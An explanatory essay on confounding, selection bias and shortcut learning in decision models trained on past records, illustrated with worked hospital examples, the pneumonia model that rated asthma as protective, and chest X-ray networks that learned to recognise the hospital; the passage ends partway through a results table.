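# Confounding and Spurious Correlation in Learned Decision Policies

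## How a true pattern in the records can mislead a decision

A learned decision policy is a rule, fitted by a computer to past records, that chooses an action based on the known features of a case. Hospitals can use one to decide whom to admit or how large a dose to give, lenders to decide whether to grant a loan, and carmakers to decide when a car brakes. The records contain the features of each past case, the action taken, and the outcome. Fitting the rule means finding which features and actions were associated with good outcomes. Not all of these caused the good outcomes, and a policy that relies on the ones that didn't can do harm even when every number in the records is correct.

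In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that holds in the data but does not reflect an effect of one variable on the other. Its best-known source is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together beyond any effect of one on the other. The textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) opens with ice cream sales, which rise and fall with violent crime because hot weather drives both. Ice cream sales can therefore help forecast next week's crime, but closing a city's ice cream shops would not reduce it.

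### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

Forecasting crime and reducing it require different quantities, and causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with effects, has a notation to distinguish them. In a medical example, P(death | treated) is the death rate among patients whom doctors chose to treat, while P(death | do(treated)) is the death rate that would result if every patient in the population were treated, regardless of what doctors would have chosen. An analyst computes the first by selecting the records of treated patients, whereas the second describes what would happen after an intervention. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, intervening to set a variable means erasing every arrow that points into it, because its old causes no longer determine its value.

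A decision depends on P(outcome | do(action)), the probability of an outcome if we take an action, but a predictive model estimates P(outcome | action), the probability among cases where that action was taken. It is hard to get the first from past records because they show only what followed the action taken in each case, not what would have happened under the alternative. Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning* (2025), start from this missing data and argue that anyone who builds a decision algorithm relies on causal assumptions, stated or not.

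In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed systems that score defendants, patients and students, and found only slim, inconsistent evidence that deploying them improves outcomes. Some schools that used early-warning scores for dropout reported clearly better graduation rates, while other districts found weak effects or none. These mixed results are unsurprising, because a dropout score ranks students by risk and doesn't measure how much counselling would help them.

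### A thousand patients

Suppose a hospital has records of a thousand patients with the same disease. Half were severely ill and half mildly ill, but nobody wrote the severity down. The doctors could see it, though, and they treated 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment helps everyone: it lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in a severe case and from 10% to 5% in a mild one. The full count, with the severity that the hospital's database lacks, looks like this:

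| | Treated | Deaths among them | Untreated | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The computer has only the bottom row, where 33% of the treated patients died, compared with 18% of the untreated. An algorithm that picks the action with the lower death rate therefore stops the treatment and predicts 18% mortality. Without treatment, 250 of the severe patients and 50 of the mild ones die, which raises mortality from 25.5% under the doctors to 30%. Treating everyone would have lowered it to 22.5%.

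The bottom row is correct. Treated patients died more often because four in five of them were severe cases, compared with one in five untreated patients. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Sicker patients get more treatment, so treatment is correlated with bad outcomes. Severity is an unmeasured confounder here, meaning one that influenced past decisions but is missing from the data. Extra care for higher-risk patients also explains why the pneumonia model in the first case below rated asthma as protective.

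Had the hospital recorded severity, the repair would be a matter of arithmetic. The adjustment formula is

P(y | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(y | a, u) P(u)

where a is the action, y the outcome and u the confounder. One works out the death rate at each level of severity and then averages, using the shares of severe and mild patients in the whole population. For treatment that gives 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.225, and for no treatment 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.30. The misleading 33% comes from the same death rates with different weights:

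P(y | a) = Σᵤ P(y | a, u) P(u | a)

which is 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.33. The whole error lies in those weights, the mix of patients among the treated instead of the mix in the population.

The derivation in *The Effects of Interventions* relies on two quantities that do not change when the hospital changes its practice. One is the share of severe patients, since a decree about treatment does not affect how sick patients are beforehand. The other is the death rate at a given severity and treatment, since the disease runs the same course whether a doctor or a rule chose the drug. Treatment no longer depends on severity under the decree, so P(u | a) becomes P(u), and the formula follows. A randomised trial removes the same dependence by assigning treatment with a coin flip. Both groups then have the same mix of severe and mild patients, apart from chance differences, so their death rates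 can be compared directly.

For the formula to work on ordinary records, u must block every path in the diagram between action and outcome that has an arrow into the action (a "back-door path"), and it must not include anything that the action affects. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, lists two further requirements. First, every kind of patient must have had some chance of each action. If the doctors had treated all severe patients, the records would not show how untreated severe patients fare. Second, "treated" in the records must mean the treatment that the new policy would give. Of all these requirements, only the one that every kind of patient had some chance of each action can be checked in the data, and only in part.

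An analyst can sometimes correct for a confounder that was not recorded. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a drug study that did not record income and social standing, which affect both who takes the drug and how much people weigh. If social standing affects recovery only through weight, adjusting for weight is enough. Likewise, if the doctors in the hospital had judged severity only from an oxygen reading in the file, adjusting for that reading would be enough. But adjusting for every available column is not a safe default, because some columns may record effects of the treatment. Blood pressure at the end of a drug trial, for example, is partly a result of the drug, so comparing only patients with equal blood pressure removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure.

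No algorithm could detect from the database alone that severity is missing. A second hospital would produce the same database if all its patients were equally ill, its doctors treated half of them at random, and the treatment raised the death rate from 18% to 33%. Stopping the treatment would save lives in the second hospital but cause more deaths in the first. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, states the general rule that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, and that every causal conclusion from observational records needs some assumption that those records cannot test.

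What an analyst can do is calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result, which is called sensitivity analysis. In the example, severe illness is four times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and it multiplies the risk of death by five to eight. Whether something that strong could be absent from the file is a question for a doctor more than for a statistician. (The bounds that such calculations yield belong with the checks on a policy's estimated benefit, further on.)

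### Four sources of a misleading pattern

A common cause is one of four ways in which a misleading pattern gets into the records. They call for different remedies, so it is worth drawing each. For the hospital the drawing is

treatment ← severity → death

and the trouble starts when somebody acts on the link between treatment and death.

Selection produces a different picture:

infection → admission ← fracture

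Admission is a collider here, a common effect of two variables. Adjusting for a collider, or selecting cases by it, creates an association between its causes. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 10% have the infection and 10% independently have the fracture, and the hospital admits everyone who has either. It admits 190 people. Of the 100 inpatients with the infection, 10 also have a fracture, while all 90 inpatients without the infection have one. A model trained on inpatients will treat the infection as strongly protective against fractures, although the two are unrelated in the town as a whole.

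An outcome is often recorded only if a past decision-maker took a certain action. Raji and colleagues use the standard term, selective labels, for such outcomes. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. If judges relied on demeanour, which is not in the files, as well as on recorded facts, then release is a collider between the two, and the released defendants are a poor guide to the detained ones.

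The third picture concerns how somebody assembled the data:

mark on the image ← source of the image → label

The label is the answer attached to each training example, such as "waterbird". A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model was meant to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the familiar example of a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates shortcuts that come from the world, such as water in the background of waterbird pictures, from those that come from sampling, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on those pictures. The survey also cites models of product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing that relied on production speed,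 which was irrelevant, instead of the forces applied to the metal. A plant manager who slowed the line on such a model's advice would reduce output without reducing defects.

Researchers use "shortcut", "confounder" and "spurious correlation" interchangeably, and the diagram for the image mark has the same shape as the one for severity. In practice, confounding and shortcuts differ in when the pattern fails. Confounding between an action and an outcome misleads as soon as somebody changes the action, even in the same hospital with the same sort of patients. A shortcut such as the signature can work for years and then fail in a new place where the mark no longer appears with the label.

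That leaves coincidence, for which the drawing has no arrows at all:

feature      outcome

In a small dataset, or one that somebody has searched long enough, unrelated variables will correlate by chance. If a dataset has a hundred records and a thousand features unrelated to the outcome, the strongest correlation between a feature and the outcome will typically be about 0.3.

### More records, and a test on held-out ones

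More data of the same kind reduces only the errors that come from chance. With ten thousand records instead of a hundred, the strongest correlation among those thousand useless features is only about 0.03. But if the hospital had a thousand times as many patients, the death rates would still be 33% and 18%. The margin of error on the gap of 15 percentage points would shrink from about 5 points either way with a thousand patients to less than 0.2 with a million, which would make the wrong answer look certain. Treatment actually lowers the death rate by 7.5 points, which is outside both ranges.

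Survey researchers know this from experience, because people who answer polls differ from people who do not. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two very large surveys that missed by double digits despite efforts to correct for selection. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites a non-random sample of 250,000 people that was only as informative as a random sample of 10. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of the 2024 US presidential election, gives the mathematics. If willingness to answer correlates with the answer, and the poll reaches a fixed share of the population, the error grows with the square root of the sample size when measured in the standard errors the pollster would report. The statistician Meng named this the Big Data Paradox. The hospital's error grows the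 same way, from about 8 standard errors with a thousand patients to about 260 with a million.

A few hundred records that include severity, or a small randomised trial, would help the hospital more than another million records that leave severity out.

The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test, in which a team sets aside a random fifth of its records, fits the model to the rest and scores it on that fifth. For models that sort cases into two classes, the score is often the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test catches coincidences because they rarely repeat in another part of the data (unless the team reuses the same test set so often that it ends up selecting for coincidences there too). But a random split preserves the other patterns. Severity influences treatment, inpatients have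 gone through the same admission process, and the signature is on the waterbirds in both parts of the data.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. Test scores can't distinguish a rule based on shape from one based on position if the test pictures share the training layout. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports the same problem in fake news and sarcasm detectors, which used text length as a shortcut, and recommends testing on at least one dataset from elsewhere.

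Testing a model on data from another source is better, but a model that relies on a shortcut can still pass if the new data contains the same shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) trained models on the outside datasets that researchers use to test question-answering models. Most of these models relied on the same shortcuts at least as much as models trained on the original data did, and for two of the datasets, accuracy fell around five times as much without the shortcuts.

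An accurate prediction can still lead to a harmful decision, and no choice of test set removes this problem. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the model predicts this accurately, so a clinician may decide to spare them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so this decision would withhold treatment from the patients it would help most.

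Monitoring the model after deployment may not reveal the harm. Suppose radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and from 60% to 62% for slow ones, and the two groups are equally large. When the hospital treats everybody, the model separates a group with 40% survival from one with 62%, which gives an AUC of 0.61. If the hospital then withholds treatment from the fast-growing group, survival in that group falls to 20%, and the AUC rises to 0.72 even though more patients die. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved for a simplified setting with two groups that the AUC never falls if the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it only to those with a good forecast. They also showed that a model whose predicted risks match the observed ones both before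 and after deployment has changed no outcomes, which makes it useless for the decision.

### When a non-causal feature does no harm

None of this makes every non-causal feature a defect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people who care about rain. One faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. If the payoff π depends on the action X₀ and the outcome Y, then

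dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action. For an umbrella, this value depends on how much rain falls, so one needs a forecast. The product after the plus sign includes the action's effect on the outcome. Umbrellas have no effect on rain, so the product is zero and a good forecast is enough to make the decision. That forecast can use a falling barometer even though the barometer does not cause rain. A rain dance has no direct value, so the decision to perform one depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

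Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for somebody who will die within the year. They predicted such deaths from 3,305 variables in the insurance claims of older Americans, leaving out deaths in the first month because the operation itself can cause those. This exclusion keeps the problem close to the umbrella example by removing much of the outcome that the action could change. They also checked whether the patients most likely to die might be the ones who would benefit most, using proxies such as doctor visits for joint pain, and found no sign of it.

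A non-causal pattern must also be stable to be a safe basis for a decision. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon. Moving the water would not brighten the sky, but a tide table can still be used to predict dark nights as long as the moon keeps its course. So a non-causal feature is harmless when the action doesn't affect the outcome (or someone already knows its effect) and the pattern still holds after the action and in a new place.

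Whether a given problem meets those terms is open to argument. Kern and colleagues suggest that prediction may suffice for hospital discharge, since sending a patient home typically does not alter the course of the disease. But it does for any patient whose recovery depends on care that only the ward provides, and Kern and colleagues themselves warn of unnoticed feedback. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) instead identifies systems with known rules as the safe cases for prediction. A program that learns Go can predict the board after any move, and a program that drives can predict where the car will be if nobody brakes, but medicine and lending have no comparable set of known rules.

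Even a sound forecast of risk doesn't determine whom to help. Raji and colleagues distinguish ranking people by risk from ranking them by how much the action would improve their outcome. The two rankings agree for the thousand patients, because treatment lowers the risk by 10 points in a severe case and 5 in a mild one. They also agree for the lung tumours, where the harm came from reserving radiotherapy for patients with the better forecast. The rankings differ when the people at highest risk gain little from the available help. For instance, many American homelessness services rank people by their risk of becoming homeless again without extra support. Raji and colleagues point out that scarce housing support can achieve more on average if it goes to those who benefit most.

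### Learning from stored decisions

Dosing a patient over several days or driving a car takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy for such a series from stored records, without trying actions out. The records come from a behaviour policy, the way doctors, drivers or earlier software made the decisions. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate the policy value of a new policy, which is the average outcome if people followed it.

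Unmeasured confounders distort both the learning of a policy and its evaluation. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of unlogged road and weather conditions, which affect both whether a driver brakes and whether an accident follows. In the hospital example, the simplest off-policy evaluation of "treat nobody" would average the outcomes of the 500 patients the doctors left untreated. It would estimate the death rate at 18%, the same wrong figure that made the policy look good during learning.

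## Pneumonia triage: the model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University looked for a cheaper way to treat pneumonia. Hospital care cost about 20 times as much as treatment at home, and many patients could recover at home on antibiotics. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the goal as a model that a physician could consult when unsure whether to send a patient home.

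The group had records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 features, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings, and 10.86% of the patients died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They measured the death rate among the patients each model rated safest, which is the error rate that matters if those patients are to be sent home. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the patients it rated in the safest 30% died.

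One of the eight methods produced if-then rules that a doctor could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author Rich Caruana had worked on the project's neural networks, reports that this method learned a rule from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors believe asthma raises the risk, so hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. None of the 46 features records intensive care or any other treatment, so the benefit of that care made asthma look protective.

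The drawing for this case has two paths:

asthma → intensive care → death

asthma → death

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads to care that makes death less likely, and the records show only the combined effect. The database recorded asthma, a sign of high risk, but not the treatment, whereas the one in the example of the thousand patients recorded treatment but not severity.

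Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of asthmatics go to intensive care, where 5% die, and the rest go to an ordinary ward, where 15% die. Their recorded death rate would be 6%, compared with about 11% for everyone else. Suppose also that 25% of asthmatics would die if sent home. A policy that sends home the patients with the lowest recorded death rate would send asthmatics home first, even though they most need a hospital bed.

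### The death risk at home

To decide on triage, a doctor needs P(death | do(home), features), the risk of death if this patient goes home, and the same quantity for admission. The 14,199 records contain no outcomes at home, because every patient was an inpatient. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged this and labelled their two predicted classes "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "home" and "hospital". Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Asthmatics are a counterexample if the intensive-care explanation is right. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would provide estimates of both risks, but Cooper and colleagues thought it unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home.

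The features also had a timing problem. For each patient, the database kept the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. An emergency doctor has to decide before most of that time has passed, and some of the findings may already reflect treatment.

A second database, from the Pneumonia PORT study, did include people whom doctors had treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used its data on 2,287 patients to predict dire outcomes, meaning death or severe complications. At the threshold the paper examined, its best neural network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. The doctors had sent 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had one. Across the country's emergency departments, the reduction in admissions would save almost $1.5 billion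 a year.

But 132 of the 394 were treated in hospital. Nobody knows how they would have fared at home, and the estimate assumes they would have done equally well there. To support this assumption, Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial of 1,743 patients, in which giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The trial is good evidence about pneumonia patients on average, but the average could hide harm to a group as small as the asthmatics. Adding outpatients to the data also helps least with patients whom doctors almost never send home.

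### Why the neural network stayed out of the trial

The project planned a clinical trial of a model for admission decisions. The team chose logistic regression, although neural networks were the obvious candidates. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method, and it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset it had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for a neural network.

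It could have repaired the asthma problem in the network, for instance by removing the asthma feature or by retraining without asthmatics. Its worry was about patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and no one could have seen this by looking at its weights. In fact, nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the network either. The team inferred it from the rule learner, which had used the same kind of records. Logistic regression had picked up the pattern too, but as a single negative weight that anyone could find and change. (Tools for explaining a neural network's predictions belong with the later checks on trained models.)

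The team gave up less accuracy than those two figures suggest. The figures match the 2005 results on the PORT data, where logistic regression scored about 0.83 when trained on 800 or 1,200 patients but only 0.77 when trained on all 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suspected that variable selection caused the drop. The readable rules scored 0.85, not significantly worse than the network. On the larger inpatient database, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at only about 0.02.

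### One curve per feature

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 inpatients with a method that is easy to read but more flexible than logistic regression. A generalized additive model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

where p is the probability of death, the x's are the features, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A straight line can't represent body temperature, because a very low temperature and a high fever are both bad signs.

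The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death, and each curve adds to it or subtracts from it. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which brings the risk to 14%, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least another 1, which brings it to at least 30%. Anyone can see why a patient has a high score by looking up the patient's position on each curve. The fitting procedure centres every curve on zero, so an editor can remove one without shifting the overall level of the predictions.

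The version in the 2015 study also included terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. One term combines age and cancer. Predicted risk rises with age in patients without cancer but is highest for the youngest patients with it. This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. Much of the small advantage over logistic regression came from the shape of the curves. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous measurements with the hand-made ranges from the logistic regression, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

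Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. It takes only two values, so its "curve" is a step down. An editor can set the step to zero or redraw it to go up without retraining the model.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended investigating further before editing either term. That caution seems right, especially for chest pain. In the 1997 variable list, what appears to be the same column is named "pleuritic chest pain", meaning pain on breathing, which can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. The pain might indicate a different kind of pneumonia and have nothing to do with care. In a later talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) added heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list of conditions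 that appeared protective.

The curves also exposed a fault in the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the database contained no values in that range. It stored both normal and missing measurements as zero, the value recorded for 91% of the patients.

The unedited model is still a good one for a health insurer, as Caruana (2017) points out in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care that hospitals actually give, and asthmatics will go on receiving intensive care whatever the insurer predicts. Editing the model so that asthma raises the predicted risk would make that forecast worse. The model suits the insurer at least until hospitals start using it to decide whom to admit, because its predictions would then affect the care patients receive.

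### Deleting a feature or redrawing its curve

Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model, the most obvious repair, would achieve very little in this database. Another of the 46 features counts how many of ten listed diseases a patient has. Asthma is one of the ten, and the other nine have their own columns, so a model could recover the deleted column exactly by subtracting those nine from the total. Even without the total, wheezing and chronic lung disease would provide part of the same information.

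For this reason Caruana advises leaving suspect features in during training and editing their terms afterwards. With the asthma column present, the model is less likely to spread the pattern over wheezing and other related features. This works better, but not perfectly, because correlated features can still share an association. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature changes the curves of others.

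Setting the asthma term to zero would also be wrong, because it gives an asthmatic the risk of a similar inpatient without asthma, and Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. The term therefore has to be positive, but a doctor has to judge how large it should be because the inpatient records can't be used to estimate it. For a patient whose other findings put the risk at 1%, an asthma term of +0.5 raises it to 1.6%, and a term of +1 raises it to 2.7%. The project's pneumonia specialist considered thresholds between 1% and 5% relevant for deciding where to treat a patient, so the choice between those two values could determine whether this patient goes home.

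The 2015 paper lists two more options. A team could leave asthmatics out of the training data, but the model would then have no basis for scoring them. Or it could record every asthmatic as a death, which would ensure their admission. Caruana and colleagues object that this confuses care with death, and it would probably also raise the scores of non-asthmatics who wheeze.

A more serious limitation is that an editor corrects only what looks wrong. Asthma stood out because its effect had the wrong sign. The model shows cancer raising risk, as expected, but if cancer patients also received extra care, it understates the risk they would face without that care, and the graph would not show this. Reading every term also becomes impractical as models grow. The same paper's hospital readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues examined its predictions for three patients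 instead of reading the whole model.

### An explanation that nobody tested

The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but people often repeat it as established fact. Caruana and colleagues give no figures on how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how they fared there compared with asthmatics on ordinary wards. The 14,199 records can't supply those figures because they don't include the patients' treatment.

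The pattern has other possible explanations. In the 2017 talk, Caruana says that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. An asthmatic who arrives early may have milder pneumonia, and some of that advantage would remain if the doctor sent the patient home. Selection could also produce the pattern, even without unusually good treatment. If doctors admit asthmatics with mild pneumonia but admit others only when they are seriously ill, asthmatics in hospital will have milder pneumonia on average. Admission would then be a collider, as it was for the infection and the fracture.

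All three explanations may be partly true, and the right correction depends on how much each contributes. The asthma term should go up a lot if intensive care accounts for the whole pattern, but by less if early arrival or selection accounts for much of it. The PORT database recorded intensive care, so researchers could in principle have compared asthmatics who received it with those who didn't, although doctors would have chosen the sicker ones for it.

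### Forecasts that hide their own harm

If a hospital had deployed the unedited model and monitored its accuracy, it would have discovered the mistake, but only after people had died. In the invented example, the death rate among asthmatics would have risen from 6% to 25%, compared with 11% for other patients. Ranking asthmatics as safer would then have been less accurate than guessing.

Other harmful models pass this test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises when people act on it, and harmful if some group fares worse than before. The lung-cancer model was both, because its use meant withholding radiotherapy from patients with a poor forecast. Pneumonia triage withholds hospital care from patients with a good forecast, so if more of them die, their outcomes become more like those of high-risk patients and the AUC falls. In simulations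 with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

AUC can also fall because the model has helped patients. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts treating its high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of them die, and the model's ranking looks worse. A team that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it. Interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats now. Even then, the proofs cover only a model with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. Neither case matches the PORT test set, where doctors admitted 59% of their patients.

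Retraining can make a self-fulfilling forecast permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which rules out patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients die as a result, and if ECMO later improves, the hospital never finds out that the treatment could now save some of them.

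*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. This would weaken the loop, but those patients are not a random sample. A doctor who overrides a poor forecast has often seen a reason for hope that isn't in the file, and that reason is an unmeasured confounder.

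Measuring what happens to patients is safer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some caregivers at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. Cooper and colleagues proposed essentially this trial for pneumonia in 1997. It avoids their ethical objection to randomising patients, since a doctor still decides where each person goes. Where a trial isn't feasible, a hospital that treats everyone above a certain score can learn something from its records. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) presents a method for when the model and the threshold may change over time. The method calculates the score each patient would have received under earlier versions of the model, and estimates the effect of treatment by comparing earlier patients with similar scores who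 did and did not receive it.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

One can also train a model from the start to predict a patient's outcome separately under each treatment option. Cooper and colleagues planned to do this with the PORT data, for treatment at home and in hospital. Statisticians now call this prediction under intervention, or counterfactual prediction. Such a model would give each patient two risks, one for home and one for hospital, and asthmatics' low death rate in intensive care would affect only the hospital estimate.

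Recent work extends the idea to more complicated treatments. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) considers questions such as how risks would change if only 10% of patients had access to a treatment. The same approach can adapt a model to a hospital that has similar patients but treats them differently. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) covers patients who return for repeated visits and may start preventive treatments, such as blood pressure drugs. It models each treatment through the risk factor that the treatment changes. A simpler model with a fixed adjustment for treatment gave inconsistent risks from one visit to the next, a problem the new approach removed. In the final version, predicted and observed risk differed by about 0.1 percentage points on average.

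That last figure shows that the model fits the observed outcomes, but those outcomes can't confirm a prediction about a treatment the patients didn't receive. The 2026 method assumes that the analyst already knows which variables affect which. The general requirement, according to Van Amsterdam and colleagues, is either a large randomised trial with detailed patient records or observational data in which no important confounder is missing.

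A trial that sent asthmatics with pneumonia home would be unethical, and there is very little observational data because doctors send so few of them home. Those few are probably the mildest cases, for reasons that may not be in their records. A model could estimate the risk for the others by extrapolating from patients without asthma, but that estimate would rest on the same kind of judgement as a redrawn curve. A hospital could instead limit the model to the kinds of patients its doctors regularly treat both at home and in hospital, and leave decisions about asthmatics to the doctors.

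## Medical images: models that read the hospital instead of the disease

Caruana and colleagues could correct the asthma pattern because asthma was a named column in their data. X-rays have no such columns, so a neural network builds its own features from the pixels, and some of those features come from the machine, the technician or the hospital. For example, technicians place a small metal marker in the picture to show left or right, and hospitals use different markers. If disease is also more common at one hospital than another, a network can score well by recognising the marker, just as one could pick out the waterbird pictures by the photographer's signature.

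### A classifier that knows only the hospital

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays to a dataset. Hospital A treats very sick inpatients, and 360 of its images show pneumonia. Hospital B sees outpatients, and 40 of its images show pneumonia. Suppose also that a classifier ignores the lungs, giving every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one.

The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, counting ties as half. Of the 400 ill patients, 90% come from A, and of the 1,600 healthy ones, 60% come from B. In 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of pairs, the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B, and the classifier ranks them correctly. In 42%, both come from the same hospital and tie. The classifier ranks the remaining 4% in the wrong order. The AUC is therefore 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75.

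A held-out test on a random fifth of the images would also give an AUC of about 0.75, but within either hospital the AUC is only 0.5. A real network will usually learn to use features of the lungs as well as the hospital, because both improve its predictions on the training data.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this effect in 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai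 images by hospital alone, as the invented classifier does, gave an AUC of 0.861.

When the researchers tested each hospital's images separately, the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's. Networks trained on just one hospital's images scored about the same at that hospital (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data therefore had not made the network much worse at reading lungs, but it had produced an overall score higher than the network would achieve at any single hospital.

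A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal markers helped, but cropping them out would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

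Training and testing at one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency images were in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

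To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the inflated scores, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
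| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
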